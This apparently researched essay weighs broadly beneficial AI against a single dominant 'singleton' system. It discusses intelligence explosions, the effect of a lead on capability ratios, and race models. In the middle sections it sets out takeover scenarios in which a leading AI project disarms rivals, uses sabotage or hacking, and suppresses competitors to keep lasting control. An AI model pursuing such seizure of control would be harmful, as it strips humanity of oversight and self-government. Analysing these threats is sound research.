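# Should AI development aim at widely shared benefits or at one dominant system?

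## The two aims and how control differs from benefit

People disagree about what the development of artificial intelligence (AI) should be for. Some want to judge it by how many people it helps, in health, food, water, energy and similar fields. A programme that aims to help people and measures its progress by the help they receive is a *beneficence-oriented agenda*. Others expect AI development to end with one dominant system, or one small group in charge of such a system, deciding everything important, and some of them would welcome that. These views largely answer different questions, namely who gains from AI and who decides what it does.

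Most people in this dispute are thinking of AI systems far more capable than narrow tools. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work, and a *superintelligence* far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. Definitions of AGI vary, however. The 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with tests that psychologists give to people and with equal weight on ten broad abilities. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still do very badly on one or two of those abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) found that it was still unclear how to measure general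 intelligence, so a claim that someone has reached AGI means little unless it specifies the definition used.

### A single power at the top

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *singleton*, the set-theory term for a set with one member, to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its two most important powers are preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

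Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart, so it need not involve AI or tyranny. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would also count as an "agency". So could a moral code that required its followers to favour one another, because once enough people had joined and could tell who else had, the holdouts would find it in their own interest to join. A singleton could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed. A world government, however, would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

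All of these arrangements could solve coordination problems on a global scale, including arms races. Bostrom accepts that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and because the term covers such different arrangements, an argument for one kind does not transfer to another. Someone who shows that a world republic would prevent wars has shown nothing about a machine owned by a single company. Bostrom also thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies. That trend gives no particular reason to expect a machine to be in control, although he counts a breakthrough in AI among the plausible routes.

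Many current worries are about something short of a singleton. Control is *concentrated* when one system, person or small group decides how people use the most capable AI, and *dispersed* when many independent people and institutions decide. A company might have concentrated control for a year or two before its rivals caught up. To become a singleton, it would need a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals if it chose to.

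The most straightforward way to disperse control over a model is to publish its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. With *open weights*, anyone with the hardware can run the model. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) describe options ranging from releasing every component, through paid or supervised access, to complete closure, where only a chosen few may even know that the model exists. They also warn that a developer's policy may not reflect how accessible a model really is. Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case, but somebody leaked them a week later. Google withheld the code for an image technique, and one person reproduced it in 11 days. However, open weights disperse control less than they seem to if only a few firms own enough computers to run the largest models.

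### What beneficence asks

In everyday use, beneficence covers acts of kindness that go beyond strict duty. In April 1979 a US national commission issued the Belmont Report on research with human subjects, available from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission treated beneficence as an obligation with two rules: do not harm, and maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. These rules can conflict when research exposes children to more than minimal risk with no immediate prospect of helping them, but may help many others later. The commission did not settle whether such research is acceptable. It addressed who ought to receive the benefits of research and who ought to bear its burdens under a separate principle, justice.

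AI ethics adopted the word "beneficence" without much of this detail. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of principles and guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. Beneficence, under various names, appeared in 41 of them, compared with 73 for transparency and 60 for avoiding harm. The guidelines that mentioned it rarely defined it, and they disagreed about whom AI should benefit. Some company documents named customers, while other guidelines named "everyone", humanity, all sentient creatures or the planet. The count predates ChatGPT and the many guidelines published since. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, report that roughly half of AI ethics frameworks leave benefit out, but they take the figure from Jobin and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence.

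London and Heidari find the omission strange, since without some benefit nothing could justify the expense of an AI system or the harms that its makers cannot remove. Vague definitions trouble them as well. If a developer's sales revenue counts as a benefit, then a product that does not work can be "beneficial". Their own account borrows from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, and they write it as

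*b = f(x; s, c)*

Here *x* is a person's resources, which may include an AI system; *c* is the person's characteristics; *s* is the conditions of their society; *f* is the way the person uses the resources; and *b* is what the person manages to do and be. A two-storey house that is safe shelter for someone with strong legs becomes a hazard to them in old age. Similarly, an AI system that expands what one person can do and be may do nothing for another, so giving people access is at best a step towards benefiting them.

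Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that every person has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their five arguments starts from the principle that you ought to do something extraordinarily good if it requires little sacrifice from you. They answer the objection that advanced AI is very expensive to build by saying that the cost should be measured against the gain, which may be vast. This weakens their argument, because the principle was attractive for requiring little of anyone, and a ruinous sacrifice can now count as minor if enough strangers benefit. They would do better to separate the cost of inventing a technology from the cost of sharing it afterwards, which is often small, though they would still have to explain, as they admit, how to keep paying people to invent.

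### An obedient AI and a helpful one

*AI Benefits Post 2*, which Cullen O'Keefe wrote while working at OpenAI, distinguishes *aligned* AI from beneficial AI, using Gabriel's list of what "aligned" can mean. Depending on the meaning, an aligned system does what its operator instructs, what the operator intends, what the operator's behaviour shows they prefer, what the operator would want if rational and informed, what is objectively in the operator's interest, or what the system morally ought to do.

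O'Keefe thinks only the moral version of alignment guarantees a beneficial system. A system that follows a particular person's instructions, intentions or preferences may do something useless or cruel, because that person may want it to. A system that serves the person's true interest can still leave everyone else worse off. O'Keefe's claim about the moral version assumes, without spelling it out, that morality requires helping people in general, which some philosophers doubt. An AI system can also do good without being well aligned, though alignment might help.

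Under a singleton, the gap between control and benefit could become enormous. Suppose engineers built a superintelligence that did exactly what its operators intended. If one group operated it, the whole world would live with that group's intentions, whether or not they were generous.

### Two questions in one

The title question offers a choice between shared benefits, which is about who gains, and one dominant system, which is about control. Specialists also combine the two issues. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, has a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and describes the concentration of power as leading to the unfair distribution. Because the category includes this causal claim, an expert who feared concentrated power but expected the gains to be shared would have had to rate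 both together.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that a claim to benefit from a technology is distinct from a right to a say in its governance. Seger and colleagues find four things that companies mean by "democratising" AI: spreading its use, its development, its profits and its governance. Spreading use and profits concerns benefit, while spreading governance concerns control. Spreading development involves some of both, because people who can build their own models gain a product and some independence. These goals can conflict, as when a public votes to restrict access to a dangerous system.

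Control can be concentrated or dispersed, and either can come with wide or narrow benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them from other practitioners for more than three generations, while mothers and children died for lack of them. They contrast this with the three-point seat belt, invented in 1959 by the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin. Volvo let every other manufacturer use the patent without royalties, and the belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Seger and colleagues show how tight control could come with wide benefit. An AI tool for discovering drugs can also find new toxins, so a designated user might run it in a restricted setting while the resulting medicines go to anyone in need. Control can also be dispersed while benefit stays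 narrow. O'Keefe observes in *AI Benefits Post 1* that profit-seeking firms follow consumers' willingness to pay. Even a market of many independent firms may therefore neglect products that would greatly help poor people.

| | Narrow benefit | Broad benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated control** | One family keeps the obstetric forceps secret | A designated user runs a restricted drug-discovery tool, and the medicines go to all who need them |
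| **Dispersed control** | Many competing firms build for customers who can pay | Every carmaker may fit the three-point seat belt without royalties |

The historical cases concern single inventions, and neither transfers neatly to a world order. Volvo's seat belt spread because the company chose to share a design it could have kept to itself. The Chamberlens' secret lost its value when a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, independently invented a similar instrument and demonstrated it publicly in 1723. Within a decade, forceps had become standard practice. A singleton could have stopped Palfijn. The four examples also show only what is possible, so someone can accept the whole table and still think that concentrated power usually ends in narrow benefit.

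### The main positions

Some advocates of dispersal describe a choice between a "Singleton" world and a "Plural" one. In the Singleton world, a single ultra-powerful AI keeps everybody safe because the most trustworthy people happened to build it first. In the Plural world, almost everyone can use capable AI from many sources, and safety comes from resilience and from checks and balances. The labels are useful, but the contrast is loaded because it reduces the singleton to one machine and its makers, whereas Bostrom's singleton might be an elected republic with plenty of variety inside it.

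People who favour a single controller often argue from danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that might in time conduct most or all of the largest training runs, with priority access to the most advanced chips. On this argument, a clear lead over every rival would weaken the incentive to race and to cut corners on safety. The paper acknowledges the drawback that the number of leading projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one. Others would trust the AI itself. A reader who replied to O'Keefe online argued that a superintelligence would know exactly what everyone wants, so democratic decisions would only add noise. O'Keefe answered that there are very good reasons to be sceptical of any undemocratic order after superintelligence. The reader's argument also assumes that the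 superintelligence would act on what it knows, which again depends on solving the alignment problem.

Defenders of a Plural world argue from history that plural societies have been resilient and have done the most for their people's freedom and welfare, while some of the last century's worst catastrophes came from too much power in too few hands. They expect accidents and misuse, but think the benefits outweigh them. Critics answer that variety isn't good in itself, since nobody would feel safer if a wider range of people owned biological weapons. The historical record is good evidence about governments, but weaker evidence about a technology that might let a small group do the kind of damage that once took a state.

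Supporters of a beneficence-oriented agenda need not take a side in that dispute. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, for instance, set a standard for judging institutions and expect a mix of means to meet it, including open model releases, free services, state provision and coordinated global action. Only some of these disperse control. The weakness of this position is that its supporters can postpone the question of who decides until someone else has settled it.

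OpenAI has tried to promise both wide benefits and limits on concentrated power. Its early filings, which Fortune (2026) compared year by year, referred to benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The Charter commits the company to use any influence it obtains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all and, under the same heading, to avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power". In *Our principles*, chief executive Sam Altman (2026) gives power more prominence. He writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and he thinks the latter is much better. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also describes a shift since the Charter towards economic questions, such as who gains from automation. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) went on to promise everyone on Earth a "personal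 AGI", together with an international organisation that could help to slow frontier development when necessary. A personal AGI would let more people use the technology, but being a customer does not in itself give someone a say in how OpenAI runs the system. Altman does say that democratic processes, and not AI companies alone, should settle the key decisions.

Keeping one pledge in OpenAI's Charter would concentrate AI development by leaving fewer independent projects at the frontier. OpenAI promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

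## How one system could gain and keep control

Companies have led the AI field before without dominating anything larger than a market. The argument that a future leader could dominate the world starts with AI systems taking over AI research. Capability would then rise very quickly, in an *intelligence explosion*. The leading project would pull far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which it would use to stop its rivals from ever catching up.

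Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as work in progress, outlines how an AI project could become a world government in practice, even if nobody set out to create one. Suppose a project builds the first AGI and knows how to align it. Somebody has to decide what to align it to, and the most obvious approach gives the project's governing board the final say. The board would then control the AGI and any systems the project built later. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board could dominate everyone else unless others checked it in time. It might hand power back, for instance by publishing the model's weights, but only if it chose to.

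Forethought says the likelihood of this depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Speed is how fast capability rises. Scale is how long rapid progress lasts, since longer progress produces a more capable system. Concentration is how well the project can manage without outsiders, such as the firms that make its chips. Forethought says only that current evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, long and concentrated. It also calls an intelligence explosion "fairly likely", but doesn't argue for that.

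### Whether AI research feeds on itself

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *Paths to singleton*, an online essay on how AI might come to power, quotes this classic argument.

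Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why it might not. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, or research may run short of something that AI cannot supply, such as computers for experiments. They ask when progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training computers, and they call this a self-sustaining acceleration. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in a finite time, which is far stricter than the usual meaning.) Their condition is

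*r × e × c > 1*

Here *r*, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from more than 50 benchmarks. Then *e* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point, and *c* is the number of points that better algorithms add.

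Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which makes *r* about 1. The estimate for *c* is 6.5, meaning that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To sustain an acceleration, *e* must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues check how close the industry is by using the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

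However, the paper also cites an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. Other corrections raise the threshold. For example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the authors assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. Because these estimates are so uncertain, the calculation is more useful for deciding what companies should measure than for judging whether they have crossed the threshold.

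People may not notice when AI self-improvement starts to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. It compares the strength of the self-improvement feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When the number is above one, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. It can pass one before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid even when it is below one.

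Anthropic's own records show that Claude is quickly taking on more of the company's AI research and development. In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of this work Claude performs, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4 Claude "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and no measured area had reached level 5. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Claude was grading its own contribution. Even if the grades are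 fair, they don't measure how much faster the research goes.

The gap between how much AI speeds up coding and how much it speeds up a whole project can be large. Anthropic says that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company adopts, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint. If writing code takes half the time in a project, a system that writes it instantly only doubles the project's speed.

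AI agents also made only small contributions in a test on a real research problem, The Decoder reports. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, set six models to work on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The agents started from an advanced record and could spend up to $10,000. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples, and cite several researchers who think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

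None of this rules out an acceleration. Two of the economists behind the 15% threshold wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that progress might fizzle out for lack of data, computers or experiments, but that the evidence for any one of these limits was not overwhelming. An acceleration could also begin before level 5. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report from February for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

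### How a time lead becomes a capability gap

Suppose that capability, on some measure, doubles at a steady rate, and that a rival always stays the same length of time behind the leader. The rival today is where the leader was one lead ago, so

*capability ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)*

With a four-month lead and a four-month doubling time, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. If the doubling time shrinks to two weeks and the lead stays at four months, the lead covers between eight and nine doublings, and the leader is ahead by a factor of about 400.

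How long the fast progress lasts matters as much as its speed. The ratio reaches 400 only after four months of fast progress. If the leader's progress returned to its old pace after four weeks, the ratio would peak at about 7, then fall back to 2 once the rival had made the same burst of progress.

The example assumes a fixed lead, but the lead would change in a real competition. Rivals might close the gap by copying, or the leader might widen it by using AI researchers that nobody else has. The ratio also measures capability rather than power, so even a huge ratio doesn't show who would win a war. If capability is measured by the length of task a system can complete, a factor of 400 is the difference between an hour's work and ten weeks of full-time work.

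So far, leads have been short. According to Epoch AI, 17 models topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between March 2023 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, though OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Any difference in score, however small, counts as a change of leader. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were 0.3 points apart, well within the margin of error. The count also tracks models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor in first place, OpenAI's o1, led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. The count covers only released models, and a project in the middle of an intelligence explosion might well keep its models for its own use.

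Stanford HAI (2026) also found several models close together at the top, using a different method in which people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 rating points of each other. On the usual chess scale, a 25-point gap means that voters would prefer the first model's answer to the fourth's about 53% of the time.

Open-weight models are further behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put their average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points. Epoch had found a lag of three months in October 2025.

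These figures are good evidence that nobody had a decisive strategic advantage in mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen in an intelligence explosion, because under the formula, an ordinary lead becomes very large when the doubling time falls. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power.

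### From a lead to lasting control

Strong countries and companies usually trade with weaker ones instead of seizing what they own. *Paths to singleton* gives two reasons: conquest takes a lot of resources, and the most valuable resource is often people's skills, which a conqueror cannot take. Both reasons might fail for an AI system far stronger than any of its rivals. It could win using few resources, and copies of it could run on captured computers and use them as well as their previous owners did.

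Forethought lists what the first project to develop superintelligence might quickly do, including automating more than 99% of the economy, building an army, disarming other military powers without bloodshed, and using sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from developing it. Forethought admits that the list is speculative. This is the least supported step in the argument, because Forethought doesn't explain how a project would achieve these outcomes. Readers who find them implausible, though, may be judging by what today's armies and companies can do.

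The holder of a decisive strategic advantage would be under pressure to decide quickly whether to use it, because rivals who keep working would close a lead of a few months in about that time. Bostrom says that an agency with such a lead could use its superior technology to stop others from catching up, especially in fields essential to its security. The agency would then be a singleton rather than a temporary leader. People might also use AI to seize their own government from within, which would not require a lead over the whole world.

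Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to prevent internal challenges. *Paths to singleton* calls stability overwhelmingly likely because a singleton would have both the motive and the means to suppress competitors. That may be true of outside competitors, but the essay assumes that agents inside the singleton who share the same goals will coordinate so well that they count as one agent. Yet a human board with a superintelligence at its disposal would still have members who quarrel and die. Technology could also work against central control. Bostrom suggests that wider use of cryptography would make some kinds of singleton harder to form.

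### Obstacles, and the replies to them

Some sceptics doubt that intelligence is the main limit on technological progress. In an essay summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho complain that predictions of nanotechnology and giant space structures often rest on AI progress alone, with no serious analysis of how hard these things are to build. AI research also has physical limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If better AI researchers need more experiments, they will need more chips. Some better algorithms may help only on larger machines. Building data centres can also meet local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

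Shortages hold back everyone, so the leader could stay ahead in a slower race, but slow progress also keeps the capability ratio small and gives rivals and governments time to respond. A better reply to the objection about shortages is that control might not require much construction. A project that could break into computer systems at will might cripple its rivals before building any factories. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow, easily checked work such as software and mathematics than across the board. Whether such narrow superiority would be enough to dominate a state with an army is a central question in the dispute.

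Theft and imitation could prevent a lead from growing. Rivals who know that a method works can often reproduce it faster than the leader can find the next one, and *Paths to singleton* doubts that a leading team could keep its algorithms secret. Anyone who stole the weights would have the leader's model at once. In a fast explosion, however, the stolen copy would soon be out of date. At a two-week doubling time, it would be a factor of 4 behind after a month. To keep up, the thief would have to use the copy for their own research, which would take about as much computing power as the leader has. Theft therefore threatens a leader most when its rivals already have large data centres.

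States could intervene too. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because the company's own government has far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. This is a strong objection to a company ruling the world, but a government that took over the project might come to rule the world instead. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold essential parts of the chip supply chain, until they received the model weights. Forethought replies that an alliance containing the whole supply chain would be harder to threaten, and it also prefers an interim coalition of democracies for other reasons. The reply shows how a singleton might form, but that singleton would depend on a treaty as well as on AI.

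In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler expects AI to develop as a growing range of services rather than as a single all-purpose agent. Each service would perform a bounded task, and some would develop new services. AI research could then accelerate, and the services could become superhuman, without any one system improving itself and pursuing its own goals. If companies sold or rented out these services as they were developed, rivals could use the best AI available to build their own services.

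*Paths to singleton* accepts that a market of this kind would favour many centres of power, but points out that the leader might stop maximising its income and turn all its AI capacity to self-improvement. Drexler's model also describes how people build AI, which doesn't settle who controls it. A government that owned every important service could rule through them as a singleton without ever building a unified agent. By August 2026 Anthropic had some 30,000 AI agents at work on its most-used internal platform at any one time, and Raj reports that a monitor checked each action before an agent carried it out. These agents look much like Drexler's services, except that one company directs them all.

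## What a single controller could prevent

The best argument for a singleton is that it could prevent problems that exist only because nobody is in charge. In a *coordination failure*, each party does what makes sense for itself, and the combined result is one they all dislike. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of a year's income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. Someone who abstains loses the money and changes almost nothing. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% could tempt half of humanity. A world ruler could ban the action.

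In his earlier note on singletons, Bostrom picked out four coordination problems that may be especially important for humanity's future: arms races, a race for resources in space, extreme inequality, and evolutionary pressure in harmful directions.

### From arms races to evolution

A singleton could prevent arms races because it would have no rival state to arm against. When one state arms, its neighbours feel less safe and arm as well, until all of them are poorer and none is safer. Such races are expensive even without a war. The American and Soviet arsenals reached about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, and Bostrom reckons that scrapping all or most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars and reduced the danger. New weapons could make arms races worse if they favour whoever strikes first, because two states that both want peace might then attack out of fear of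 each other.

Nobody owns the star systems that space colonists have yet to reach. A group that stops to use its resources carefully may lose the next system to a faster group, so each has a reason to spend what it finds on speed. Bostrom cites a model by Robin Hanson which predicts that, without a singleton, colonists would burn up much of what they were competing for. A singleton could instead allocate territory, provided it formed before any colonies became independent.

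Bostrom includes extreme inequality among the reasons for having a singleton. In his example, a state, an elite or an individual gains a decisive advantage, perhaps through superintelligence, and takes enormous resources for itself. The winner might well become a singleton, which makes the reason look odd, but Bostrom argues that an earlier singleton could have shared the benefits more fairly. This argument supports putting a good singleton in place before a bad one can form, not helping whichever private project happens to pull ahead. It also assumes that the earlier singleton would be fairer, which the definition of a singleton doesn't guarantee.

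Evolutionary pressure is the most speculative of the four. Bostrom sees no firm reason to think that evolution will always push in desirable directions. If minds could run on computers and copy themselves, those that put everything into making copies would soon outnumber those that spent time on friendship, music or the welfare of others. A singleton could change which traits spread, for instance by limiting how fast minds may copy themselves. One reply is that selection favours minds that are patient and acquisitive, and a mind that cares about distant generations has as much reason to be both as one that cares only about copying itself. Competition might then reduce some selfish pleasures but not concern for the future. This reply holds only if minds can reliably pass their values on to their successors.

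For the near future, the case for a single controller rests mostly on preventing arms races, especially the race to build AI, because space colonies and self-copying minds are some way off.

### Why racing teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

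A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose

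*s = µ / (e × n)*

as long as *µ* is smaller than *e × n*, and complete safety otherwise. When *µ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team with no rivals would take every precaution, since it would win anyway.

More teams mean less caution because each has a stronger incentive to cut safety. A small cut raises a team's chance of finishing first by an amount that depends on *µ* but not on the number of rivals. It also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, but the team would have won only one time in *n* without the cut, so the risk added by the cut shrinks as *n* grows.

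Merging teams therefore reduces the risk in this version of the model, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend it as the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors. They also suggest that teams reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk drops from 50% to zero with two teams, and from 80% to 60% with five. Two friendly teams can be as safe as one, which weakens the model as an argument for a single controller.

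The authors were surprised to find that the risk can also rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. If *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take every precaution. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows its own capability, and to 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has the most to gain from skipping a precaution.

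Adding teams can even make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is rarely weak. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. It is hard to say which case resembles the AI industry, because nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real companies.

The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. But a lone developer who didn't know how to make a superintelligence safe could cause a disaster without any competition. A participant in the online discussion *AI arms race* suggested, more hopefully, that an AI system may need some safety to be effective in the real world, so even a team in a hurry would have reason to take some care.

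### When many people could do great damage

A race has only a handful of competitors, and they might reach an agreement. A technology that would let almost anyone cause a catastrophe is a harder case. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), but the urn might also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

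Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

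Nuclear weapons are hard to make, which is largely why no private group is believed ever to have had one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had been easy to make. Punishment would deter most people, but he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If one of them could do enough damage alone, halving their number would still leave thousands, and Bostrom guesses that it might cut the overall risk by only 5% or 10%.

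People who favour concentrated control of AI worry about systems that could design new weapons or build better AI. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but nobody can specify in advance how much power such a system would give. A balance of power among the owners of these systems might therefore not last. The argument does not apply to weaker models, and some people who accept it would still publish those models' weights.

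A short calculation shows how much the number of holders matters. Suppose that *N* people have some dangerous capability and that each has a probability *p* of misusing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

because (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that all of them refrain. Let *p* be one in a million, a figure chosen only for illustration. With 10,000 holders, the yearly chance of misuse is about 1%. With a million holders it is 63%, and the chance of getting through a decade without any misuse is about one in 22,000. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) also uses a two-parameter model, with one parameter for how lethal a civilisation's biotechnology is and another for its psychology and social conditions, to estimate how long a civilisation might last once thousands or millions of people could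 end it.

A defence that stops 99% of attempts would cut the chance that any one holder succeeds to one in 100 million a year. With a million holders, the yearly risk would fall back to about 1%, the same as if 99% of them had been denied the capability. A good defence can therefore replace a strict limit on access, at least for a while. But a 1% yearly risk still adds up to 63% over a century, and if the number of holders grew to 100 million, the yearly risk would be 63% again despite the defence.

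This calculation assumes that attacks are independent of one another and that defences fail independently, and both assumptions may be wrong. One attack may inspire others, which would raise *p* for everyone just when defenders were busiest. Defences may also fail together, because once an attacker publishes a gap, later attackers can use it, and the 99% figure no longer applies. But the risk may come mostly from a few identifiable people. Screening them out would then do nearly as much good as restricting everybody, which is the idea behind Bostrom's suggestion of background checks for staff in certain laboratories.

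### Better defences

The first alternative to a single controller is defense strong enough to make attacks fail. The power needed to threaten the world keeps rising, because the rest of the world acquires new technology too. AI that helps someone create a disease can help others develop a treatment, and a large state would normally have better AI than a lone attacker.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has built a programme around this idea. He calls it *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, and it aims to speed up technology while favouring the kinds that protect people and avoiding central control. He set it out in a 10,000-word essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to Fortune (2023). Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people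 extreme and opaque power". Bostrom's similar principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Bostrom thinks this can gain time but cannot by itself solve a problem in which destruction remains easier than protection however far technology advances.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) thinks that decentralised and democratic societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all, and eventually rule by the strongest. He can therefore agree with supporters of a single controller about what would follow if attack had the advantage, but they disagree about whether it will, or whether people can prevent it by investing in defence first.

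An attacker needs only one kind of attack to work, so defenders have to stop every kind. In a discussion of the online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critic adds that after discovering a protective technology, people may have to deploy it everywhere and keep it running, while a dangerous technology may need to work only once. The essayist replies that the outcome depends on relative costs, so a cheap enough vaccine or mask could defeat a more expensive disease. Relative costs do matter, but comparing them per person makes defence look cheaper than it is, because defenders may have to protect billions of people, including those whom no attacker would have reached. However, far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, and they have far more money.

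### Treaties without a ruler

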